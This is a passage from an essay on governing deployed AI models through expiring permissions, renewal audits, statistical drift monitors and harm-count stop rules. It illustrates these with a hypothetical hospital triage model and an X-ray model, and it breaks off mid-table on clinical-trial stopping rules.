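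The formula assumes that events arrive independently at a constant rate, that each one invalidates all the evidence, that the evidence is sound and fresh when the term begins, and that every renewal restores it completely. Real events don't fit these assumptions exactly. For example, if the developer releases a new version every March, a permission that runs from February to February relies on invalid evidence for most of its term, so it would be better for the permission to end in March. Invalid evidence doesn't mean that the model has become unsafe.

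A 3-month permission runs on invalid evidence for 0.64 months if the evidence is fresh when the term starts. If the auditor takes two months to write up the test, this rises to about 1.3 months. The hospital can avoid the increase by counting the term from the last day of the test data, not from the day someone signs the permission.

The hospital can estimate the rate from its change log. Four such events in two years suggest an average of one every six months, but with so few events the true average could plausibly be one every two to 22 months or so. It therefore makes sense to start with a short expiry interval and lengthen it if the log shows few new events.

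Shorter intervals increase spending on renewals. If each renewal costs *c*, evidence becomes invalid at a rate of *r* per month, and running on invalid evidence does *h* of expected harm per month, the total cost of renewals and harm is lowest at the interval *T* where 1 − (1 + *rT*)e^(−*rT*) = *cr*/*h*. With invented values of $20,000 for *c* and $15,000 for *h*, the best interval is a little over five months. If *h* is four times as high, it is just over two months. If *c* is larger than *h*/*r*, renewal costs more than the harm it prevents at any interval.

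Putting a price on missed patients is contentious, but a rough figure is enough in this example because the total cost changes fairly little with the interval. The best interval costs about $8,800 a month, compared with $9,900 for three-month terms and $10,200 for twelve-month terms.

Ending a permission when listed events occur can achieve more than shortening its term. Suppose a 12-month permission also ends on listed events, and the list catches four out of five of the events that matter as soon as they happen. Uncaught events arrive on average once in 30 months, and the model runs on invalid evidence for at most 2.1 months of the year. Renewing every three months with no list leaves slightly more, 2.6 months, and requires far more audits. But the list works only if staff report events honestly.

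### What renewal should require

The hospital should bear the burden of proof for renewal, and the pass mark should be set before the term begins. Under Srivastava's rule, evidence supports a claim about a rate only if the upper confidence bound is at or below a limit fixed before the test. For the triage model, the hospital would have to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

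A small hospital can hardly meet this requirement every quarter, because only about 100 patients who need intensive care arrive in three months. If the model misses 3 of them, the number expected from its card, the upper bound on its miss rate is 7.6 percent and the permission lapses. The model passes only if it misses at most one patient, so a model with a true miss rate of 3 percent would fail about four times in five. With 400 patients over a year, the same model would still fail about four times in ten, and with 800 over two years, about one time in eight.

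A strict burden of proof combined with a short interval can shut down a good model simply because there are too few patients to test it on. Pooling two years of cases helps, but it hides a recent decline. If the miss rate doubled to 6 percent in the last three months, the two-year figure would rise only to about 3.4 percent. A sensible compromise is to require both the strict bound over the last 800 cases and a raw miss rate below 5 percent over the last 400.

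Even then, there will be too few of the oldest patients to rule out a miss rate above their 10 percent limit. The hospital would have to pool its data with similar hospitals or accept weaker evidence, and it should record which it chose.

Brundage and colleagues would have faster-changing things checked more often. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year, and releases and incidents would trigger their own reviews. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as settings and user behavior. The hospital could check the version, the threshold and the oxygen readings every day and repeat the full test once a year.

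*There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) describes how Texas reviews state agencies, and a renewal review could follow the same steps. An agency first evaluates itself, and then commission staff separately analyze its performance, costs and necessity. The commission holds public hearings and recommends whether to continue, reform or abolish the agency, and the legislature decides. At the hospital, the self-evaluation would include the change log, the incidents and the auditor's unfinished recommendations, and the nurse who doubts the scores for elderly patients could object at the hearing.

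### Time limits already in use

Article 44 of the EU's AI Act limits how long certificates from notified bodies, the outside organizations that assess some high-risk systems, can last. The limit is five years for AI covered by the product safety laws in the Act's first annex, which include those for medical devices, and four years for the high-risk uses in its third annex. Each renewal requires a reassessment and has the same limit. If a system stops meeting the requirements before its certificate expires, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

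The 2026 amendments kept these limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which entered into force on July 27. The regulation postpones the obligations for high-risk systems and rewrites part of Article 43, on how to assess them, but does not change Article 44. Most providers of the systems listed in Annex III may assess their own systems, and those that do have no certificate to expire.

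If the evidence supporting an AI model's certificate were invalidated every six months, a four-year certificate would be based on invalid evidence for 42 of its 48 months, unless a change prompted an earlier reassessment.

The EU is much stricter with drugs that it approves early, on incomplete data, to address an unmet medical need. A conditional authorization lasts one year, and the company must apply for renewal six months before it ends (European Commission, 2006). The application must include an interim report, and the authorities publish the studies the company still has to complete and their deadlines (PPRI, *Conditional marketing authorisation*). Each year a committee of the European Medicines Agency recommends renewing the authorization, refusing renewal or converting it to a standard one (BioPharm International). A standard authorization lasts five years and usually has no time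 limit after one renewal (EUPATI, *Non-standard marketing authorisations*).

The EU thus sets short terms while the evidence is thin and longer ones as it accumulates. That is a good pattern for AI, except that a model should not earn unlimited permission by passing two tests. An approved drug is still the same molecule ten years later, but an AI product may be on its twentieth version.

The six-month lead time would also suit AI badly. If the evidence fails on average once in six months, what the company submitted has only a 37 percent chance of still holding on the expiry date. EFPIA (2015), the European trade body for drug companies, complained that the yearly renewals take a lot of administrative work and overlap with the safety reports that companies already file. A regulator could reduce that burden by accepting one set of evidence for both.

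### Whether renewal is a real test

US states have tested expiry by default on their own agencies since 1976. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 recent reviews of boards and laws in 11 states, of which 104 (21 percent) ended in elimination. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees, accounts for most of the eliminations, and without it the rate is about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing in 48 reviews.

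A low rate of elimination doesn't prove that the reviews are perfunctory, since most boards may deserve to continue, and some improve because a review is coming. Baugus and Bose examined a small, unscientific sample of 15 sunset reports. Seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, and five led to renewal with no significant changes. Cases in which reviewers wanted to end something are more informative.

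Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched 40 years of records for occupations that had stopped needing a state license. They found eight cases, two of which came from court rulings. Sunset committees had sometimes recommended ending a license, but nobody acted on the recommendation. Thornton and Timmons blame lobbying by the licensed professions and the high cost of the reviews. A survey in *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* similarly suggests that agencies with more influence and constituent support can easily resist change. A wealthy developer with a popular AI model would have both advantages.

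Reviews also seem to become less effective over time. Surveys cited in Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* counted 271 agencies and boards terminated by states in the first six years and 325 in total by January 1989. That leaves only about 54 for the following six or seven years, although the two counts come from different surveys and may not match exactly. States probably terminated the easy cases first, and the economist Ryan Quandt adds, in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, that agencies learned how to survive a review and the process became routine.

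Quandt's study with Tanner Jones found that the economic gains from sunset laws taper off about five years after adoption, which is consistent with the falling number of terminations. The study's main estimate, a 27 percent rise in economic output per person within ten years, is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states.

Some reviews no longer carry a threat of expiry. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, only two of the 30 agencies the Texas legislature reviewed in 1991 were exempt from abolition. The legislature abolished three outright, and it abolished another five and transferred their functions elsewhere. In the 2024–25 cycle, the commission reports, nine of the 12 entities under review were exempt, which means they continue if the legislature does nothing.

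A sunset law also needs people to do the reviews, and Baugus and Bose report that each review can take several hundred to several thousand hours. They cite a Nevada study that estimated Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews. But the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina dropped its program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they saved. Daniels reports that nearly all the states that had given up their sunset laws by 1990 had weak legislatures, often with part-time members and few professional staff. Qualified AI auditors are also scarce, so a rule requiring yearly renewal of every model could fail for the same reason.

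Under accelerated approval in the US, a company can sell a drug on preliminary evidence while it runs a confirmatory trial to check that the drug helps patients. The trial's results are due by a deadline, but missing the deadline doesn't end the approval, which continues unless the company gives it up or the FDA starts proceedings to withdraw it.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counts 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. The overdue trials were about 20 months late on average, according to Medical Economics, and four drugs had trials between five and almost twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, spent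 more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials (AJMC, 2025).

Another study covered trials that were already complete or due, which gives a better measure of punctuality. HCPLive reports that 54 of 100 such trials were late. Companies had completed 27 of the late trials by September 2021, a median of one year after the deadline.

Some of these delays were surely unintentional, since patients have little reason to join a trial of a drug that their doctor can already prescribe. The figures support the argument for an expiry date, because a company that can keep selling without the evidence has less reason to hurry. They don't measure how well an expiry date works, since these approvals had none. The inspector general also found that the FDA has difficulty withdrawing drugs when trials fail to confirm their benefit, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

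Congress later gave the FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before approval, and required companies to report progress every six months, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Similarly, a hospital could hire the auditor for the renewal before it switches the model on.

### What expiry costs, and how to reduce it

People come to depend on a model that works. A critic quoted by AJMC said that taking patients off a drug after its approval turns out to be a mistake is a "huge disruption". At the hospital, nurses who have followed the score for two years may have lost practice at judging patients by eye, so patients could be in more danger just after the hospital stops using the model than they were before it was introduced.

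A deadline can also lead to a rushed replacement. If the audit of Triage 2.3 is running late in November, the department may be tempted to install Triage 2.4 or a competitor's product, with less evidence behind it than the model it replaces. To prevent this, any replacement should need its own permission. Another risk is that a committee that has renewed a model three times without trouble may stop reading the file. It helps to have one member argue against renewal and to require a recorded vote with reasons. Quandt similarly recommends that legislatures vote on each renewal rather than extend automatically.

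Early notice gives the hospital time to prepare for a lapse, but the hospital still needs another way to triage patients. Nurses could work without a score, or the hospital could use an older version of the model that still has a valid permission. Staff should practice with the fallback before they need it, because a written plan doesn't show that a department can handle a busy Saturday night without the model.

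Some laws add a wind-down period. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report*, an agency terminated under the state's sunset process continued to exist until June 30 of the following year. That is reasonable for an agency that has become unnecessary, but it would be a poor rule for a model that has just failed a safety test, since the hospital would keep using it for months after learning that it misses too many patients.

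A short extension makes sense if the model has passed every check so far and only the auditor is late. It should not be repeatable, because twelve 30-day extensions in a row amount to another year without a test. Subtracting the extension from the next term removes any advantage of being late. An extension should never delay an emergency stop.

### A model clause

The clause below is for the invented hospital. The numbers are starting points that the hospital would adjust to its own data.

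1. **Scope and term.** Staff may use Triage 2.3 to rank adults on arrival in the emergency department. This permission ends 12 months after the last day of the test data on which it rests.
2. **Events that end it early.** The permission ends at once if anyone installs a new version, changes the threshold, or uses the score for children or for deciding whom to send home. It also ends if a patient dies or suffers serious injury and the medical director can't rule out that the score contributed. Changes that the auditor approved in advance, in writing, don't count.
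3. **Downgrade.** If any other validity condition on the model card fails, the score may from that day move patients up the queue but not down. The permission ends after 30 days unless the auditor confirms that the hospital has fixed the problem.
4. **Application.** The head of the emergency department must apply for renewal 60 days before the end date. The application includes the change log, all incidents, the number of scores that nurses overruled, and the status of each audit recommendation.
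5. **Test.** An auditor whom neither the department nor the developer chose runs the model on the hospital's latest cases. The model passes if the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is below 5 percent over the last 800 patients who needed intensive care, and its raw miss rate is below 5 percent over the last 400. The auditor also reports the counts for each age group.
6. **Decision.** A committee with no members from the department votes on renewal and publishes its reasons. If it has not voted to renew by the end date, the permission lapses.
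7. **Extension.** The committee may grant one extension of up to 30 days, only if the auditor is late and every validity condition holds. The next term is shorter by the same number of days.
8. **Notice and fallback.** The hospital warns staff 60 days and 14 days before the end date. In each term, the department works at least two full shifts without the model, one of them at night or on a weekend.
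9. **Switching off.** The software stops displaying scores when the permission ends. The hospital's chief information officer is responsible for checking that it has done so.

The developer of a general-purpose model could use the same structure with different entries. The downgrade might disable certain tools or restrict access to vetted customers. The fallback would probably be the last version that passed an audit, so the developer would have to keep that version running and renew its permission too. Switching to the older version wouldn't help if it has the same fault.

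## Detecting distribution shift and ending permission automatically

The hospital's permission for Triage 2.3 lasts up to 12 months, and the model could start to fail gradually during that time without any event that would end the permission early. A monitoring rule tracks the model's error rate and ends or narrows the permission when the rate exceeds a threshold set in advance.

### Why the alarm should respond to harm

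Inputs change all the time, so an alarm that responded to every change would go off almost constantly. For each quarter from 2018 to 2023, Williams and colleagues compared the inputs to their Australian admission model with its training data. By a standard index, the mix of patients' complaints had shifted strongly in 23 of the 24 quarters. The model still ranked patients well but forecast bed demand badly, so the shift would have mattered to a hospital that used it to plan beds but not to one that used it only for ranking.

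A harmful shift is a distribution shift that raises the model's error or harm rate beyond a tolerance set in advance. The Australian case shows that the error has to be measured on the task people use the model for. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a monitor should ignore shifts within the tolerance, because needless alarms cause delays and make the model more expensive to run.

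It's also hard to tell by looking which shifts will hurt a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Moving the digit within the image was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, but it hurt the network's performance more than blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag over it.

A model can also get worse when its inputs seem unchanged. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports testing a model on 152 later patients, who did not differ significantly from the original group in the outcome or in any of the six inputs. The model still ranked patients well, but its calibration slope was only 0.58, so its predicted risks were too extreme. With only 152 patients, the researchers could have missed a moderate shift in the inputs, but a hospital that monitored only inputs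 could have missed it too.

### The test, step by step

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that follows the error rate directly. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the hospital chooses an error measure, a tolerance and an acceptable chance of a false alarm. Here that chance is 5 percent, split equally between the two bounds below.
2. It tests the model on labeled cases, meaning cases with known correct answers, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. The true rate exceeds this bound with a probability of at most 2.5 percent.
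3. Once the model is in use, the hospital updates the average error since deployment whenever a correct answer arrives. It then calculates a lower bound on that average. The probability that this bound is ever too high, at any check, is at most 2.5 percent.
4. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The error measure can be anything with a fixed maximum. A hospital could count a missed patient as ten times as bad as a needless alert. Or it could use the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, which penalizes poor calibration.

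Step 3 needs a special kind of bound because an ordinary one is valid for only one look at the data. Each further look adds another chance of mistaking random variation for a real change. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an ordinary test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that an ordinary test on a rolling window, repeated with every new observation at the usual 5 percent level, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

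The Podkopaev and Ramdas test has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the model runs and however often anyone checks. An alarm is false if the true average error in use has never exceeded the pre-deployment rate plus the tolerance. In that case, the alarm can go off only if the upper bound was too low or the lower bound was at some point too high, and each has a probability of at most 2.5 percent. The proof doesn't require the cases in use to resemble each other, so the guarantee still holds if patients change gradually.

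The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is safe. The model is presumed fine until there is strong evidence against it, so it can avoid an alarm without the strong evidence in its favor that renewal requires. A model with an error rate just below the alarm threshold could run for years and still deserve to fail at renewal. That is a good reason to keep the calendar expiry date even with an automatic alarm.

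### A worked example

Suppose another hospital uses a model to find fractures in X-rays. It tests the model on 2,000 labeled cases, and the model gets 10 percent of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/0.025)/(2 × 2,000)), or about 3 percentage points, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 13 percent. Adding a tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm line at about 18 percent.

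The hospital then replaces its X-ray machine, and the error rate jumps to 25 percent. If the model had already handled 1,000 cases at the old rate, its average error after *m* more cases is (100 + 0.25*m*)/(1,000 + *m*), which crosses the alarm threshold when *m* is about 1,150. If it had handled 10,000 cases at the old rate, crossing the threshold would take about 11,500 more. Each earlier case delays the alarm by slightly more than one new case, because the test averages over the whole period since deployment.

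The lower bound has to cross the line too, and it is below the average by a sampling margin. A formula in Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, can be adapted to answers that are simply right or wrong. After *t* cases, the margin is

0.85 × √((ln ln 2*t* + 3.84)/*t*)

This margin is 6.5 points after 1,000 cases and 2.1 points after 10,000, about one and a half times the margin for a single look. Including it raises the delay to about 3,100 cases after the short good run and 16,500 after the long one. By the end of the longer delay, the model has made about 2,500 more errors than it would have at its old rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that a shift can be detected sooner with bounds that adapt to how much the errors vary, but no bound removes the delay that a long good record adds.

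Restarting the test removes most of the effect of earlier good results. The hospital starts a new test with every case, keeps the earlier ones running, and raises the alarm when any of them crosses the threshold. The test that started when the new machine arrived includes only results from after the change.

Running thousands of tests makes a false alarm more likely, so the guarantee changes. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, prove that if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most *α*, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/*α* cases. An *α* of 2.5 percent guarantees an average of only 40 cases, which is too few to be useful, so each test needs a much lower limit. They also describe a stricter version in which each new test has a lower limit than the one before, and the limits add up to 2.5 percent. The detection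 delay then grows again with the length of the good run, but only logarithmically.

The table applies the same margin formula to each design. It assumes that the 13 percent bound is right and that errors occur at exactly the expected rate, so real delays would vary around these figures.

| Design | False alarms while the model is fine | New cases needed after 1,000 good ones | New cases needed after 10,000 good ones |
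|---|---|---|---|
| One test | At most a 2.5% chance, ever | 3,100 | 16,500 |
| Restarted, each test allowed 1 in 100,000 | First one after at least 100,000 cases on average | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Restarted, with shrinking allowances | At most a 2.5% chance, ever | 2,400 | 2,900 |

At 100 X-rays a day, the last design would detect the problem after 29 days instead of 165, with the same guarantee against false alarms. That makes it the best choice here for a permission that ends automatically.

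None of these designs is fast enough for the triage model. Only about 400 patients a year count toward its miss rate, so even 1,700 cases would take more than four years to collect. The hospital could also monitor the Brier score, since every visit contributes to it, but that score might barely change if the model began to miss a few more very sick patients.

### When correct answers are scarce or late

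The calculation so far assumes that a radiologist checks every X-ray. If radiologists have time to label only 5 of the 100 each day, the 29 days become 580.

Even complete labels can arrive late. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, staff typically learned the outcome after one to three days for a transfer to intensive care, up to two weeks for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Treatment can also distort the labels. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers on the ward, the warning looks like a false alarm.

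*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much delayed labels can hinder drift detection. In its simulation, the precision of a mental health model (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began if labels were immediate, and later if they took a week. With realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulation. Monitors of the model's 22 inputs were no substitute, because they raised occasional alerts even before the drift began, and the alerts didn't track the size of the drift.

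One remedy is to combine a few real labels with many provisional ones from a second model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the real labels to correct the second model's bias. Suppose the second model estimates that the X-ray model got 12 percent of 1,500 unlabeled cases wrong. On 100 cases that radiologists have labeled, it estimates an error rate of 11 percent, but the radiologists' labels give 15 percent. The second model therefore seems to understate errors by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 16 percent.

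The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on that model's quality. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, and the method relies less on a poor one. The labeled cases must still be a random sample of the same stream. If radiologists label only the X-rays that look difficult, the correction will be wrong.

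In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the combined method raised the alarm modestly earlier than the same test on real labels alone. They gave the monitor 1 labeled and 15 unlabeled cases at each time step. In an image task, the true error crossed the safe limit at step 600, and the combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone. When they monitored a language model that answered questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. With better second models, the alarm came even earlier. The researchers allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that wanted 5 percent would have to wait longer for an alarm.

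*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that applies the same idea to batches, such as a week of a product's traffic. Its guarantee is approximate, and the approximation is good only if each batch contains enough real labels. Anyone who relies on such a tool should ask how many labels each batch had.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no new labels. The method uses old labeled cases to train a second model to predict where the main model makes large errors. It then tracks the share of new cases that the second model flags and raises an alarm if that share rises too far. The second model only has to separate the worst cases from the rest, which is easier than predicting the size of each error.

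Without new labels, the false-alarm guarantee depends on wrongly flagged cases not becoming more common after deployment, which nobody can check without those labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in their experiments. On artificial shifts, the method detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. On US census data, where a model trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states and later years, only about 2 percent of its alarms were false, but it detected just 48 percent of the harmful shifts. The method is likely to miss changes that leave the inputs looking the same, such as when a new virus makes the same symptoms more dangerous.

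The hospital can also count missing and late inputs as soon as they occur. Kopanitsa found that these counts worsened before calibration did, or at the same time. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used data on 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals and detected significant shifts without labels, including in laboratory tests and in where patients were admitted from. Updating the models in response to detected drift significantly improved their performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Label-free signals therefore seem useful as early warnings, though they are weaker evidence of harm than counted errors.

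### How often deployed models degrade

Nobody has a reliable overall rate of model degradation. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets, a figure that is widely quoted. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade, since the combinations came from several fields.

Kopanitsa's study gives some of the best evidence on unchanged models in daily use. For each system, the table compares AUROC (how well it ranks patients) and calibration during validation with the same measures from the seventh month of deployment onward.

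| What the system predicted | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within a day | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| An adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

In the first six months, the first two systems' AUROCs fell by only 0.01, but calibration had already worsened. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Monitoring only calibration would also have been a mistake, because the scan-based system's AUROC fell the most while its calibration worsened the least.

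Other models show smaller or more mixed changes. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months of silent testing on 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in validation. The model's most predictive input was the label "None Given" as the reason for an appointment. That label had become much rarer by the end of the project, perhaps because staff were filling in the form more carefully.

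Mortality models for intensive care in Hong Kong aged much better. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that researchers trained on single years of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested on data from 2018. Even the model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data. For mortality over time, the researchers reported only AUROC, which measures ranking, so calibration may have drifted more.

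Some apparent degradation comes from the choice of measure. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, one score fell from 0.881 over the first month of testing to 0.777 over the full year. That score depends on the share of claims denied, which had fallen from 45 to 33 percent. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell by only 0.035. A clause ending permission when the first score dropped could have shut the model down largely because insurers were denying fewer claims.

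Together, these studies suggest that a hospital should expect some decline within a year or two, more often in calibration than in ranking, but they don't support a single expected rate. Retraining can help. Williams and colleagues cut the average error in daily bed forecasts from 7.4 beds to 4.0 by retraining every six months, and retraining every three months did no better. Even with retraining, the error grew over the six years.

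### What counts as shift for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no fixed set of inputs and no single error rate. A company might use one to answer customers in January, connect it to the refund system in March, and open it to users in another country in May. Each change is a distribution shift, even if the model stays the same. The provider may also replace the model without notice and keep the same name.

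Such a company can still monitor for harmful shift if it divides the model's work into tasks and defines an error for each, such as a refund outside company policy. A single overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one task. If 5 percent of questions concern medicine doses and the error rate on those rises from 10 to 50 percent, the overall rate rises by only 2 points, within a 5-point tolerance. Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality fell in only one topic. A test on the pooled data never detected the decline, but separate tests for each topic did. Separate tests must share the false-alarm allowance, so each needs stronger evidence before it alerts.

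People can't grade every conversation, so companies often use another language model as the judge. That model can change too, so a drop in the average grade means either that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. A company that wrongly blames the product wastes money rolling it back.

Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of items that people have already graded and have the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these old items, so a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human grades means that the judge has changed. Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. The method correctly identified an unannounced switch of the judge's model in all 60 runs. After a change to the judge's instructions that also set off false alarms about the product, it correctly attributed the problem to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The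 whole system cost about 64 percent as much as having the expensive judge grade everything.

Li's rule is to blame the judge when both alarms go off close together, because the judge's grades can no longer be trusted as evidence about the product. But the product may also have got worse, so a company should have people regrade a sample of recent conversations before it dismisses the alarm.

Error rates can miss two other kinds of change. Connecting the model to the refund system may make each error more expensive without changing the error rate, so a new tool should trigger a review regardless of the statistics. And if ten users out of a million start using the model to plan break-ins, no average will change noticeably, so detecting this misuse requires counting cases of serious harm.

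### What an alarm should do

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. Depending on the danger, crossing a threshold could lead to an investigation, a temporary suspension or a supervised update. A permission should state in advance which response follows each signal, since a department that depends on the model will be tempted to choose the mildest response.

Ending permission automatically makes sense when counted errors have passed the threshold, because no committee has to meet and nobody has to argue against a popular tool. The main argument against it is that some alarms are false. Suppose 1 model in 10 suffers a harmful shift during its term and the test catches every one. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 100 models would produce 10 real alarms and 4 or 5 false ones, so about 69 percent of alarms would be real. With the 75 percent false-alarm rate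 of the ordinary repeated test, only 13 percent would be real, barely above the triage model's break-even chance of 1 in 10. Staff who had seen seven out of eight alarms turn out to be false would probably start ignoring them.

Narrowing the permitted use keeps some of the model's benefit and is suitable when people know where the model fails. If the X-ray model fails only on images from the new machine, the hospital can keep using it on images from the others. To establish this, the hospital needs separate tests for each machine or group of patients. Narrowing is risky when nobody knows the cause, because the fault may affect more cases than those already found.

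A forced review is the right response to label-free signals, such as a rise in missing inputs, because many of them will turn out to be harmless. A review can find the cause and may be the only way to learn that the labels or the judge changed. But if the model keeps running at full scope until the review finishes, the department has no reason to hurry. The permission should lapse after, say, 14 days unless the reviewer has cleared the model in writing. Retraining alone should not clear the alarm, because the retrained model is a new version and needs its own test.

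Any automatic rule gives people a reason to influence its inputs. If radiologists know that a few more recorded errors will switch off a tool they like, they may mark the model's answers as correct when the images are unclear. Having people outside the department label a random sample without seeing the model's answers helps. The auditor should also test the monitoring system by running a copy of it on old cases in which a quarter of the answers are deliberately wrong, and checking that the permission would have ended.

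## Stopping a model when harm crosses a threshold

The error-rate tests described above can need thousands of labeled cases, so it may take months for them to end a model's permission. Some failures hurt people much sooner, and the first sign is often a complaint or an injury report. A harm threshold is a level of measured harm, set in advance, at which someone must restrict or stop the model. Enforcing it requires a kill switch, which includes both a technical way to stop the model quickly and a person with the authority to use it.

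### What to count

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines in 2 million conversations a week. The company counts a report as serious if someone needed medical treatment after following the assistant's advice. It should write this definition down before launch, because once reports arrive it will have a reason to classify the doubtful ones as minor.

Srivastava separates failures from harms, and the threshold should count harms. If the assistant gives a wrong dose and a pharmacist catches it, the assistant has failed but nobody is hurt. But an accurate answer about which dose is dangerous can harm a suicidal user, and a monitor that counts only wrong answers would miss that harm.

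The number of serious reports should also be divided by the number of conversations. Six reports a week are 3 per million conversations, and if use doubles, 12 a week represent the same risk to each user. But only conversations that could lead to the harm should be counted. If the company adds the assistant to a shopping app and most of the new questions are about sunscreen, the rate per million falls while people who ask about medicines are in as much danger as before.

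Reports also arrive late, and many harms are never reported. If people report one serious harm in ten, 6 reports mean that about 60 people were injured. The company can estimate the reporting rate and the usual delay by following up with a random sample of users who asked about doses.

For some harms, the threshold should be a single credible report. Under the hospital's model clause, for example, one death that the score may have contributed to ends the permission. A weekly count is better for harms that happen at some background rate even when the model works as intended.

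### A weekly limit of 13 reports

Suppose the assistant normally averages 6 serious reports a week and the reports are independent. If the average is *λ* per week, the chance of exactly *k* reports in a week is e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k*/*k*!. With *λ* = 6, the chances of 0 to 12 reports add up to about 99.1 percent. A rule that stops the assistant at 13 or more reports therefore causes a false stop in about 0.9 percent of weeks. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false stop is about 37 percent.

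If the true rate doubles to 12 a week, each week has about a 42 percent chance of triggering the stop. The average wait is 2.4 weeks, during which about 14 serious reports above the normal number come in. If reports take two weeks to arrive, about 26 extra harms occur before the stop.

| Stop at | False stop in a given week | At least one false stop in a year | Stop in a given week once the rate has doubled | Average wait after doubling |
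|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 reports | 4.3% | 90% | 65% | 1.5 weeks |
| 13 reports | 0.9% | 37% | 42% | 2.4 weeks |
| 15 reports | 0.14% | 7% | 23% | 4.4 weeks |

Smaller increases are harder to catch. If reports average 9 a week, a limit of 13 triggers in only 12 percent of weeks, so the company should also run a test that accumulates evidence across weeks.

The limit has to change with the number of conversations. At 4 million conversations a week, 12 reports are normal, and a limit of 13 would stop a sound assistant in 42 percent of weeks. Doubling the limit to 26 would be too lax. A limit of 22 causes a false stop in 0.6 percent of weeks and catches a doubled rate in 69 percent, so a larger service can have a rule that causes fewer false stops and catches more real increases than a smaller service's rule.

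The chance of a false stop depends heavily on whether the reports are independent. Suppose the average of 6 reports a week comes from only 3 events, because the patient and the doctor both report each one. The average stays the same, but weeks with 13 or more reports become much more common, and the chance of a false stop within a year rises from 37 to 83 percent. The company should therefore merge reports about the same event and count events instead. Merging doesn't help when a news story prompts many people to report separate injuries that they would not otherwise have reported.

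### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Most large trials of risky treatments have a monitoring board of outside experts who see the results while the trial is running. The company paying for the trial normally doesn't see them. The board checks the data several times, which raises the chance of a false finding. Five checks at the usual 5 percent significance level carry about a 14 percent chance of at least one. A hospital that repeatedly checks a model's error rate has the same problem.

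Statisticians have devised several ways to keep the total near 5 percent. The table shows how small the p-value has to be before the board considers stopping a trial with five looks. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect.

| Rule | First look | Third look | Last look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
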